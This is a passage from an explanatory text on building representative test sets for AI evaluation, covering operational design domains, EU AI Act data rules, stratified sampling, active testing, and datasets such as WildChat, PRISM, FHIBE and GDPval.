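### Operational design domains

Engineers working on automated driving define the conditions of use more formally, as an operational design domain. This is the set of conditions under which a driving system should operate safely, and it might restrict a vehicle to certain roads, weather and traffic. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) traces the concept to car safety. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that the European Union Aviation Safety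 Agency applies it to any AI-based system.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that these conditions belong in the claim itself, not in a later qualification. They discuss a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo travel with benchmarks for human drivers. Comparing crashes per mile is far better than comparing crash counts alone, but the result still depends on whether the human benchmark matches the places, roads and conditions in which the cars drove. The researchers would need more evidence to extend the conclusion to other conditions.

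A list of permitted conditions should also state how often each one occurs, because the score depends on those frequencies, as it did with the two accents. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how leaving them out can lead to a dispute. A supplier guarantees 90% accuracy on photographs of cats and dogs. Two testers use different proportions of each animal and measure 94% and 86%, so only the second reports that the supplier missed the guarantee.

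Wiesbrock proposes attaching frequencies to the conditions in the domain and using the result as a requirements document, in which the customer also sets the quality targets. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), aviation objectives already call for data that spans the combinations of conditions in the domain and follows its distribution. Drawing a sample that meets these objectives is a separate task.

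The advantage of an operational design domain over a remit or a context brief is that software can monitor some of its limits while the system is running. But engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* points out. The limits for a whole system may also not match the limits of the model's data. For example, a pilot thinks about weather, while a model that guides landings by camera depends on properties of the image. For the rail operator, a domain could list posts, regions and application formats, but the screeners' habit of trusting the top of the list would fit better in a context brief.

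### What EU law requires of test data

The European Union's AI Act will make part of this step a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A provider may combine datasets to meet these criteria.

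Under paragraph 4, datasets must take into account the features of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the system is intended to be used, as far as its purpose requires. Providers must also document their assumptions about what the data measure and represent, and identify gaps that would prevent compliance. These rules still apply to the test data of high-risk systems that involve no model training.

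These obligations are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Annex III includes employment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes, so a hiring tool like the rail operator's would fall under the earlier date. If the supplier put the tool on the market before then, the rules would apply only after a significant change to its design. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

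Article 10 sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative" data. Whether data qualify depends largely on the intended purpose, which the Act leaves the provider to specify. Suppose the hiring tool's supplier had tested it on applications for office jobs in large cities. Those data would poorly match a stated purpose of ranking applicants for rail controller jobs in 20 regions. If the supplier described the purpose only as "supporting recruitment", it would be harder to show what the data lacked. A buyer can reduce this problem by writing its own claim and asking the supplier for evidence that addresses it.

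### How the definition goes wrong

**Vague descriptions of users** can hide the people most likely to have trouble. "HR staff" at the rail operator includes screeners who read hundreds of applications and managers who consult the chatbot during a meeting. An evaluator who tested only the managers might find no over-reliance, even if screeners were accepting whichever applicants came out on top. For the classroom chatbot, Schwartz and colleagues suggest recruiting teachers from different schools, with different levels of seniority and experience with AI. They also recommend including people who do not use AI, because it can affect them too.

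Lin and colleagues call it a recurring mistake to begin with the available data instead of the decision. Choosing the setting to suit existing data is tempting because it avoids collecting more. The main example they give is California's disengagement reports, in which companies testing automated vehicles recorded how often the automated system was switched off or a person took over, along with the miles driven. Each company chose its own vehicles, routes and conditions, so a safety ranking based on these reports, though easy to make, could be misleading.

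Suppose two companies have identical systems that disengage once per 1,000 miles in suburbs and ten times per 1,000 miles downtown. The company that does 90% of its driving in suburbs will report 1.9 disengagements per 1,000 miles, and the one that does 90% downtown will report 9.1. The second looks almost five times worse because it tested in harder conditions.

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" that records the capability being tested, the opportunities for failure, the conditions of use, how the data arose and who had access to them. Like context specification, it is still a proposal. Sparck Jones had already warned against assuming that a large, miscellaneous collection must be suitable test data, and asked whether data gathered for one purpose could legitimately be used for another.

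The same mistake can occur when defining an operational design domain. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* builds a domain by drawing a region around sampled conditions. This helps when nobody can specify the limits in advance. But if every recorded flight took place in clear weather, the region will exclude fog, even if pilots will need the system then.

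**Failing to consult the people affected** can leave whole constructs out of the evaluation, and the rail example comes close to doing this. Holmes and colleagues name job candidates among the affected groups and recommend involving people whom the evaluation criteria could disadvantage. But they list interviews only with HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders, and the sample brief does not include candidates among its stakeholders. An employer might raise any of the four concerns in the example. An applicant might instead ask whether the tool misreads a career break, or whether a rejected candidate can get a person to review the decision.

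Hutchinson and colleagues observe in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* that under-represented groups are less likely to be represented on the development team, so their views of harm and benefit are easier to miss. They suggest that even a handful of insightful comments from affected communities can be an invaluable complement to quantitative metrics. The rail operator could, for example, interview a few recent applicants, including some it rejected, before settling the list of constructs.

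## Choosing how the test set should represent the population

Specifying the people and occasions a result should describe doesn't settle how the test set should resemble them. The EU's AI Act requires "sufficiently representative" data, but the telephone company could defend several very different sets of 1,000 calls as representative, and the same system would get a different score on each. The company could pick ordinary calls, keep the 40/60 mix of accents on its line, include every kind of request and phone, or make sure it has enough calls from people it suspects the system serves badly.

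### What "representative" can mean

In four papers from 1979 and 1980, William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller surveyed uses of the word "representative". Ochsner (2021), in *Representativeness of Surveys and its Analysis*, reports that they found nine meanings, and more confusion among statisticians than among journalists. One meaning was simply praise for the sample, which they paraphrased as "Take my word, without evidence, that my sample will not lead you astray." Another, the "absence of selective forces", concerns how the sample was selected, regardless of what it contains. Other meanings were typical cases, a miniature of the population, and coverage of the population's different parts. Recent work on fairness adds the deliberate inclusion of particular groups.

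| Meaning | Question it answers | Calls the company would collect |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cases | Does the system handle an ordinary call? | A few dozen straightforward orders and cancellations |
| Proportional match | How often will it be right on this line? | Calls in the proportions in which they arrive |
| Coverage | Which kinds of call does it get wrong? | Some of every kind of request, accent and phone, however rare |
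| Inclusion of particular groups | How well does it work for these people? | Enough calls from each named group to measure its accuracy |

**Typical cases** are easy to collect and will show whether a system works at all. The danger is that whoever picks them also decides who counts as ordinary. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, give the example of *Middletown*, Helen and Robert Lynd's 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, which many readers took for a portrait of America. The Lynds wanted a city "as representative as possible" of American life, but they chose one whose small Black and foreign-born population was, by their own account, unusual for an industrial city. They then left its Black residents out of their results.

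**Proportional match**, which Kruskal and Mosteller called a miniature, can hold for only a few features at once. Ochsner repeats a calculation with eight ordinary features, including sex, marital status, region and income. Their combinations make 57,600 cells, so a test set of 1,000 people would leave at least 98% of the cells empty. An evaluator therefore has to choose which features to match, preferably those that affect accuracy.

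A test set designed for **coverage** includes every relevant type of case, regardless of how often it occurs. *Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that reads street signs and is due for release in the United States, Indonesia, Japan and the United Kingdom. The test set would contain every type of sign in each country, however rare, and, if lighting matters, signs lit as they are in that country.

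For **inclusion of particular groups**, Bergman and colleagues start from the people whose words, faces or experiences the model processes. These people are often not the model's users. Doctors use a system that screens X-rays, for example, but the most important groups to include are patients. On the order line, the agents are the users, so a test set balanced by agents' age or region could still omit whole groups of callers.

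### Where the meanings conflict

For *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) read 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two conferences in 2021. They found appeals to coverage in 93 papers and to a proportional match in 25, with some papers making both. A system's average score on a dataset built for coverage does not estimate how often it will be right in use, because the dataset's builders decided how common each kind of input would be.

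The same researchers measured the conflict with census data from California. They trained one model to predict income from a sample that matched the state's mix of age, sex and race, and another from a sample that favoured people with unusual combinations of those characteristics. On test data with the state's real mix, the second model's squared error was about 5% higher (0.832 against 0.792), but the disparity between its predictions for White and Native American people was lower by one measure (0.16 against 0.24). The experiment varied only the training sample, so it shows how each choice affects a model, whereas favouring unusual people in a test set would change the score a model receives.

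Coverage can also conflict with equal numbers. Chasalow and Levy describe Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji's proposal for "user-representative" sets, which include each group of users equally, whatever its share of the population. Bergman and colleagues, who do not adopt equal shares as a rule, give the example of a detector of hate speech in Portuguese, for which a random sample of posts would come mostly from Brazil. If experts found ten times as many distinct hateful phrases in Portugal's Portuguese as in Brazil's, equal numbers of posts would cover Portugal's phrases much less fully, and the test set might need ten times as many examples from Portugal.

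Their argument is sound for finding failures. Comparing error rates between countries, however, depends on how many posts come from each country and whether the evaluator drew them at random, because a list of distinct phrases gives a rare insult the same weight as a common one.

A fair random draw can also produce, by chance, a sample that doesn't match the population. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, traces the ideals of fair selection and a matching sample to Anders Kiær, the Norwegian statistician who promoted sampling in the 1890s. Kiær wanted a selection procedure free of personal choice and also a sample that looked like the population.

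In 1934 Jerzy Neyman largely settled the matter for survey statisticians by applying the word "representative" to the method of sampling. As Zhao quotes him, a method is representative if it lets the statistician give every possible sample a confidence interval, and these intervals miss the true value no more often than a limit set in advance, whatever the population is like. Chasalow and Levy point out that people therefore need not have equal chances of selection, as long as the statistician knows the chances and corrects for them. This suits an evaluator with several questions. A test set with 500 calls from each accent group can come from a representative method, even though its mix of accents differs from the mix on the company's phone line.

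### Dividing 1,000 calls between two accents

The company can now turn its choice into a sampling design, a rule that sets each call's chance of selection. In **simple random sampling**, every call has the same chance. In **stratified sampling**, the evaluator sorts calls into groups, called strata, and draws a set number at random from each.

Let W be a group's share of real use, p the system's accuracy on that group, and n the number of its calls that the company labels (by writing reference transcripts for them). The estimate of overall accuracy is the sum of W × p̂ over the groups, where p̂ is the accuracy measured in the sample. When the sample is a small part of all calls, the standard error of this estimate is

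√(Σ W²σ² / n)

where σ = √(p(1 − p)) measures how much results vary within a group. With 95% accuracy on accent A and 75% on accent B, σ is 0.22 for A and 0.43 for B. Three common rules divide a total of N labels among the groups:

- **Proportional allocation** gives each group N × W labels.
- **Equal allocation** gives every group the same number.
- **Neyman allocation** gives each group a number proportional to W × σ, which minimises the standard error of the overall estimate.

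The table applies them to the company's line, where 40% of callers have accent A and 60% have accent B.

| Design | Calls from A and B | Standard error, overall | Accent A | Accent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | About 400 and 600 | 1.19 points | About 1.1 | About 1.8 |
| Proportional | 400 and 600 | 1.15 points | 1.09 | 1.77 |
| Equal | 500 and 500 | 1.23 points | 0.97 | 1.94 |
| Neyman | About 250 and 750 | 1.10 points | 1.38 | 1.58 |

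Simple random sampling does slightly worse than proportional allocation because the mix varies from draw to draw. A typical draw contains 600 calls from group B, give or take 15, and a draw with too many will make the system look worse than it is. Proportional allocation removes this source of error. Neyman allocation moves some of the labelling to group B, which is larger and whose results are less predictable.

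Neyman allocation improves the estimate of overall accuracy only slightly. It needs about 915 calls to match the precision of proportional allocation with 1,000, and it measures group A less precisely. Using equal numbers of calls from each group doesn't make the estimates equally precise either, because it takes more calls to estimate an accuracy of 75% to a given precision than one of 95%.

Under equal or Neyman allocation, the company must also weight each group's accuracy by that group's share of real use. Without the weights, the proportion of correct calls would average 85% in the equal sample and 80% in the Neyman sample, while accuracy on the line is 83%.

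Neyman allocation is also difficult to apply because σ depends on the accuracies that the company is trying to measure. If the company guessed them the wrong way round, with 75% for A and 95% for B, the formula would assign about 570 calls to A and 430 to B. The standard error would rise to 1.31 points, higher than under simple random sampling. For this reason, *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) recommends proportional allocation to people who test computer vision models. It recommends Neyman allocation only when the advance predictions of performance are well calibrated, meaning that they agree on average with the results.

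An evaluator can instead learn σ while labelling, by starting with a few calls from each group and adjusting the division as results come in. According to *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (2019), too much of this exploration results in almost uniform sampling. The company also wants to measure wrong cancellations, which will have a different σ from transcription errors, so the best division for one may be poor for the other. With only two groups and so little to gain, proportional allocation is a sensible default if overall accuracy is the main question.

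### When a group is small

Proportional allocation fails when the company needs a separate result for a small group. Suppose 2% of callers have a third accent, C, on which the system is also 75% accurate. A random sample of 1,000 calls will contain about 20 of theirs, which gives a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20) = 0.19

or 19 percentage points either way. (The formula is itself rough for so few calls.) A result of 75% would be compatible with a system that fails nearly half of these callers and with one that serves them as well as most others. The overall score offers no protection. If accuracy on group C collapsed from 75% to 25%, the average would fall by one point, which is less than its standard error.

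To narrow the margin to 5 points, the company needs 0.75 × 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.05)², or about 290 calls from group C. A simple random sample would need about 14,500 calls to include that many.

Drawing 290 calls directly from group C costs far less, if the company can identify those calls. If it labels 1,000 calls total, 710 remain for other callers. Assuming the system is 90% accurate on them, the margin of error for overall accuracy grows only from about 1.9 to 2.2 points, while the margin for group C shrinks from 19 points to 5.

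Giving the original 20 calls more weight would raise the group's influence on the average but would not add any of its missing variety. Bergman and colleagues compare this to making copies of the calls.

Real groups can be even smaller. Native Americans made up 0.9% of the Californian records that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about nine. Combining characteristics also quickly increases the number of labels needed. Three accents, two age bands and two types of phone make 12 groups, which would need 3,480 labels at 290 calls each. Bergman and colleagues see no clear point at which to stop dividing groups, and suggest asking experts and the affected communities which differences matter. Of the 32 dataset papers they reviewed from a 2022 conference, only three explicitly considered groups when building their datasets.

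### Rare cases with severe consequences

Some inputs should be overrepresented in a test set because mistakes on them do unusual harm. On the order line, a caller who says "please don't cancel my order" could lose it if the transcript omits "don't". Suppose 0.5% of calls contain such a request and the software wrongly cancels the order in 10% of them. A random sample of 1,000 calls would contain about five of these requests, and there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the software would handle all five correctly.

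The company could therefore collect 200 of these calls on purpose. If the software wrongly cancelled 20 orders, the company would know that the software fails on roughly 10% of such requests, give or take 4 points. The company should not find the calls by searching the system's own transcripts for "don't cancel", because that search would miss the calls in which the system left out "don't".

The company can't tell from these 200 calls alone how often customers will lose orders, because that also depends on how common such requests are. If they make up 0.5% of all calls, wrong cancellations will occur on 0.05% of calls, a small part of the company's 1% limit. If they make up 5%, wrong cancellations will use up half the limit. To weight the result, the company needs to estimate the share of such requests from another source, such as a random sample of calls to the line.

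Survey researchers routinely oversample some groups and then correct for it with weights. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe a study that predicted suicide attempts from a US survey. The survey oversampled Black people, Hispanic people and adults aged 18 to 24, and researchers then weighted the data to match the civilian population.

Weighting cannot make a hand-written or hand-picked test set represent the population, because its cases had no known chance of selection. Bergman and colleagues discuss CheckList, a tool that generates sentences covering a wide range of language and exposed previously unseen bugs in popular language models. A test set like this can show that a fault exists. But a model's overall failure rate on it depends on how many sentences of each kind the testers included, and they could raise that rate by adding more of the hard ones.

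### Choosing informative items with active testing

Labels are often the main expense, especially when only an expert can judge an answer. **Active testing** uses a second model, called a surrogate, to choose which inputs to label. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) start with a pool of unlabelled inputs and give the surrogate a few labelled examples. The surrogate then estimates the loss of the model under test on each input. The evaluator samples inputs at random, with higher probability for those with higher estimated loss, and obtains labels only for the sampled inputs.

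The plain average over such a sample is biased because the evaluator deliberately favoured inputs the system was likely to get wrong. Suppose the surrogate marks 200 calls in a pool as hard and 800 as easy, and the system gets 50% of the hard ones and 95% of the easy ones right. Its accuracy on the pool is 86%, but if the company labelled 50 calls of each kind, the plain average would be around 72.5%. Berrada and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to results from inputs that were more likely to be chosen.

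In tests on text classification, their method typically reduced the error of the estimate by 25% to 50% compared with random selection. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) worked well even for testing a model ten times larger. The method did poorly in one case, and the researchers traced this to many wrong labels in the dataset. This is probably because inputs that are easy for the surrogate have little chance of selection, so if one is selected and its label is wrong, the error gets a large weight in the estimate.

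These weights also caused problems when Liu, Liu and colleagues adapted the method to models that write out their answers, in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026). The adapted method did no better than random selection on any of four benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to inputs that were easy for the surrogate but not for the tested model, which were rarely chosen but given large weights when they were.

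They instead return to stratified sampling. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the evaluator sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning. To approximate Neyman allocation, the evaluator labels more questions from larger groups and from groups with less agreement. Each question within a group has the same chance of being drawn, so no single question gets an extreme weight.

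With 70 labels, this reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with random selection, or the typical error by up to about 15%. On average, it needed 22.9% fewer labels to reach a given precision. Part of its reliability may come from staying fairly close to proportional allocation. In place of σ, the formula uses an estimate that cannot exceed 0.5, plus a constant of 0.75, so a question in the most uncertain group is at most about 1.7 times as likely to be chosen as one in the most certain group.

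These savings matter most to a team that tests new versions of a model every few weeks and wants one overall number. Seventy labels are too few to measure accuracy in several groups. Both methods also estimate a model's score on the pool they start from, so if the company applied them to the old archive, it would get the same misleading 91% with fewer labels.

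## Obtaining test inputs and finding who is missing

An evaluator draws test inputs from an existing list or source, which survey statisticians call the **sampling frame**. People outside the frame cannot appear in the test set, however carefully the evaluator samples. The telephone company's archive is a poor frame for its order line because accent B is rare in the archive and common on the line.

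Recording its own callers would give the company a better sampling frame, but some callers will refuse. Suppose 70% of callers with accent A let the company use their recordings, and only 40% of callers with accent B do. Group A then supplies 54% of the usable recordings, although it makes only 40% of the calls, and a random sample of those recordings gives a score of about 86% instead of 83%. The company could notice the problem by counting refusals in each region it delivers to, without listening to anyone. It could not tell from these counts whether the people who refuse are harder to transcribe than their neighbours who agree.

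The table compares six sources of test inputs.

| Source | Cost and realism | Consent | Who tends to be missing | A check that exposes the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production data | Cheap for the operator; real requests | Often a setting or terms of use | Non-users, people who refuse, future users | Compare people who permit use of their data with all users |
| Volunteered conversations | The cost of a free service; real requests | Explicit, in return for access | People content with another service, or unwilling to have their chats published | Compare with a random sample from a mainstream service |
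| Recruited panels | Hourly pay; people follow instructions | Explicit, in return for pay | People who don't do paid online tasks | Compare with a census, and include tasks that people choose freely |
| Commissioned collections | High; real people, but tidier scenes | Explicit and detailed | People whom suppliers cannot reach | Look for fraudulent entries, and compare with data collected in other ways |
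| Expert-written tasks | High; realistic content, clear instructions | By contract | Occupations and duties that nobody selected | Map the tasks onto an independent list of duties |
| Synthetic inputs | Very low; uncertain realism | None from the people imitated | People whom the model imitates badly | Imitate a group that has real data, and compare |

### WildChat and the users whom free access attracts

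Companies rarely publish their users' conversations, so researchers have offered free chatbots to people willing to share theirs. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes two such chatbots, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4. The researchers put both on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host AI demonstrations. Visitors needed no account but had to accept a data collection agreement, then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish their data.

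Between April 2023 and May 2024 the services logged 2.7 million exchanges, which the researchers joined into 1,054,528 conversations. They set aside 14,743 for a separate benchmark and released the rest, which came from 204,736 IP addresses. The main cost of collecting such data is running the model, and the team had to suspend the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 for budget reasons.

WildChat's users were spread widely, with 22% of conversations from the United States, 16% from Russia and 10% from China. But Zhao and colleagues warn that most users probably worked in or around IT, because of where the chatbots were hosted, and that links on Reddit may have brought in too many people from particular forums. Anonymity may also have attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site that requires registration. One toxicity filter flagged 6.1% of user messages in WildChat,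 compared with 3.1% in a sample from another large collection of real conversations. A few users can also supply many of the inputs. One widely shared prompt for getting sexual stories out of the model appears 3,903 times, from only 211 users.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that the service was free, required no login and had none of the usual rate limits, so its users may have had lower incomes or lived in countries where ChatGPT is banned. *Trust No Bot* (2024) suggests that the collection method may have encouraged sensitive or disallowed requests. WildChat has no data on income or motives, so these explanations remain guesses.

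Comparison with another service can at least measure how unusual WildChat's conversations are. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later, larger release of WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. It grouped users by the number of days they were active, counting 1 to 10 days as low activity and 26 or more as high.

| Share of conversations about | Copilot, low activity | Copilot, high activity | WildChat, low activity |
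|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Travel and tourism | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Overall, WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heavy users, though even WildChat's occasional users wrote more fiction and code than Copilot's most active ones. The later release contained bursts of near-identical requests that looked more like software calling a model than people chatting, so Hicke and Tomlinson used only conversations from before September 2024. They could identify WildChat's users only by scrambled internet addresses, which makes its activity groups unreliable but does not affect the differences between the two services as a whole.

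Copilot is not a neutral standard either, because the sample covers only its English-language interface and people may use a chatbot attached to a search engine mostly to look things up. An evaluator whose target population is amateur novelists might reasonably prefer WildChat.

The Copilot records also illustrate two problems with production data. The first is that a random sample of conversations overrepresents frequent users. If 90% of users have one conversation a month and 10% have thirty, the second group produces 77% of the conversations. A test set sampled from these conversations represents the average conversation well, but an evaluator making a claim about the average user should sample users first.

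Current users may also differ from future ones. Between April and September 2024, simple factual lookups fell from 62% of Copilot conversations to 49%, while requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%. The shift came mainly from new users, as individual users barely changed their habits. An evaluator who tracked only April's users would have missed most of it.

### PRISM and recruited panels

A panel can include people who have never used the system. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants filled in a survey about themselves, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. They gave informed consent and earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Their pay came to about £16,000 in total,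 excluding platform fees and researchers' time.

For the United Kingdom and the United States, the researchers ordered samples of 300 people each, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Prolific's workers elsewhere were mostly in Europe and North America, so the researchers ran 33 national studies, with quotas intended to give each region of the world a similar share. The full panel still leaned towards White, Western and educated people, and everyone in it spoke English. The researchers also found some skew in the two matched samples when they compared them with recent census data, and partly corrected it.

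Participants who match a system's users can still make unrealistic requests. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for two conversations about their values, two about something controversial and two about anything they liked. The unguided conversations show how much the instructions changed what people discussed. Abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict came up mainly under the controversy instruction, while unguided conversations tended towards recipes, travel and popular culture. Zephyr-7b ranked highly on controversial topics but not in unguided conversations, so an evaluator who relied on the controversial conversations could pick the wrong model for everyday use.

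Rankings also depended on who took part. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and llama-7b ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. In another experiment, the researchers drew groups of 100 people from the US sample, let each group choose its favourite model, and measured how well that choice suited others. Compared with mixed groups, groups of white participants tended to choose models that suited the whole sample slightly better but suited non-white participants worse, so the overall average did not reveal that anyone was missing.

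### FHIBE and the price of consent

Photographs of people raise sharper questions of consent, which many dataset developers avoid by copying pictures from the web. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI commissioned from outside suppliers. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Companies may use it to test systems, such as those that detect faces or outline bodies, but may use it for training only in work on detecting or reducing bias.

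Everyone in the pictures signed a consent form designed to meet the EU's data protection law. They can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. If they do, Sony removes their images, tries to replace them and tells users to delete the old version of the dataset. Suppliers had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to people in the pictures was 12 times that minimum. Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. In most comparable datasets, annotators guess these attributes from the picture.

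Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each. It rejected nearly two-thirds of them, including 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms, so each published image cost about $30. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform added about $450,000, raising the cost per published image to roughly $74. This excludes the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers.

*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports that participants had to pass a short English test, and that Sony's project excluded residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions, and four US states, including California and Texas. Sony had aimed for a roughly even spread across 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but ended up with too many young people and too few older ones. Africa supplied 44.7% of the images and Europe 4.4%.

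Paying more for scarce groups may also have encouraged fraud. Some people appeared to submit pictures of strangers, so the team searched for copies online and looked for inconsistencies, such as a landmark that did not match the stated location. It removed 3,848 images this way. The removed images were more likely to show older people and people with lighter skin, two groups the dataset already had too few of. A final check of 400 of the remaining people found pictures of 14 online, which suggests that about 3.5% of the others were also suspect.

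Xiang and colleagues then tested existing models on eight visual tasks. Models tended to do best on people aged 18 to 29, those with lighter skin and those with Asian ancestry, and worst on people over 50, those with darker skin and those with African ancestry, though the pattern varied between models. Detailed labels helped explain some gaps. Face-matching models were less accurate for people who use "she", largely because their hairstyles varied more between pictures. Models that divide a face into parts did worse on older people, mainly because of grey or white facial hair.

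The choice of dataset could reverse a finding. Person detectors were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but for people with lighter skin on another dataset, FACET. The researchers traced much of the difference to how much of the body was visible. For one detector, the skin-tone gap was no longer statistically significant among pictures that showed most of the body. An evaluator without labels for body visibility might have attributed its effect to skin tone.

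The team also tested two general-purpose models. CLIP, which matches images with text, gave a gender-neutral label to 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she". BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, sometimes replied to a neutral question about someone's job with "prostitute" or "drug dealer", and these replies varied with the person's pronouns and ancestry.

FHIBE's pictures are easier than many that a deployed system would receive. People are usually near the centre of the frame and close to the camera, and models often scored higher on FHIBE than on datasets scraped from the web. FHIBE is therefore better suited to comparing groups than to predicting a system's accuracy in a shop or on a street.

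### GDPval and the work that experts write down

When a system has few users so far, experts can write the inputs. OpenAI's researchers did this in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to test models on office work. They began with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. They took each occupation's duties from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and had GPT-4o label each duty as digital or not. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its duties were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. The final list had 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year.

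Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation and 1,320 in all. Each task has a request, often some files, and a finished piece of work by a human expert. Other experts compare that work with a model's without being told which is which. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, graders judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models in the paper, to be as good as or better than the human expert's 47.6% of the time.

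The selection leaves out smaller sectors, lower-earning occupations and manual work. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute the limits on sectors and occupations partly to their budget. Within the chosen occupations, the published tasks involve 208 of 1,470 O*NET duties, or 14%, by the paper's count. Experts rated the tasks 4.5 out of 5 for representativeness, but they rated only tasks that had been written, so their ratings cannot show which duties were missed. The published set also has five tasks per occupation, so its average gives a small occupation as much weight as a large one.

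The tasks also exclude much of what makes office work difficult, such as talking to colleagues, using a company's own software and working out what the boss wants. When OpenAI cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble inferring the missing context.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, compares GDPval with two similar tests. By February 2026, the top score on GDPval was 74%, counting ties. The top score was 30% on APEX-Agents, where a model has to find what it needs among many irrelevant files, and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, which was built from projects that freelancers had sold. The three tests also differ in subject, length and grading, so realism cannot explain the whole gap. Brand and Burnham expect models with higher scores to be more useful,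 but they do not think that even a perfect score on such self-contained tasks would mean that a model could do a whole job. They also found that about 5% of GDPval's tasks assume a date that has now passed. One calls for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, which may be easier for a model that can search the web for what happened.

Checking a benchmark's list of occupations against O*NET shows where to add tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks covering 36 occupations missing from GDPval's original 44, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers. The typical new task comes with six files, compared with one in GDPval. The additions improve coverage but are not a sample weighted by each occupation's share of GDP.

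### Whether language models can stand in for missing users

A language model can write thousands of requests in the voice of people no other source reaches. Some recent results are encouraging. Embedding models ranked similarly on synthetic and real book data in *SHELF*. GDPval's automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

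Other results are less encouraging. The same grader agreed less with experts when it judged the stronger OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. Hicke and Tomlinson had a model label whether Copilot users had completed their tasks. Two people agreed with each other on 62% of a deliberately varied sample, while the model agreed with one of them on 52% and the other on 39%. After adjusting for how common each label was, the researchers estimated agreement at 72% and 81% across all conversations. In WildChat, many conversations the model marked as incomplete had no definite task, such as those in which the user typed only "Hi".

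Most of this evidence concerns models as judges. Writing what a missing person would have asked is a different skill, and there are reasons to expect models to do it poorly. An evaluator would usually describe the imaginary user by age, gender and country, but these traits predicted only part of what PRISM's participants discussed, and people often rated answers to the same question differently. BLIP-2's replies about jobs also suggest the kind of detail a model may add to a sparse description. A direct test needs real and simulated people in the same study, as in *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses both in experiments on personalised models.

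The telephone company could generate a small set of synthetic calls in accent B and compare the system's accuracy on them with its accuracy on real ones. If the system transcribed 88% of the synthetic calls correctly but only 75% of the real ones, the company would know not to rely on synthetic calls to estimate its error rate. The company cannot make this comparison for a group with no real recordings, so synthetic calls for that group, like CheckList's generated sentences, can uncover faults but not measure how common they are.

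### Demographic data and privacy

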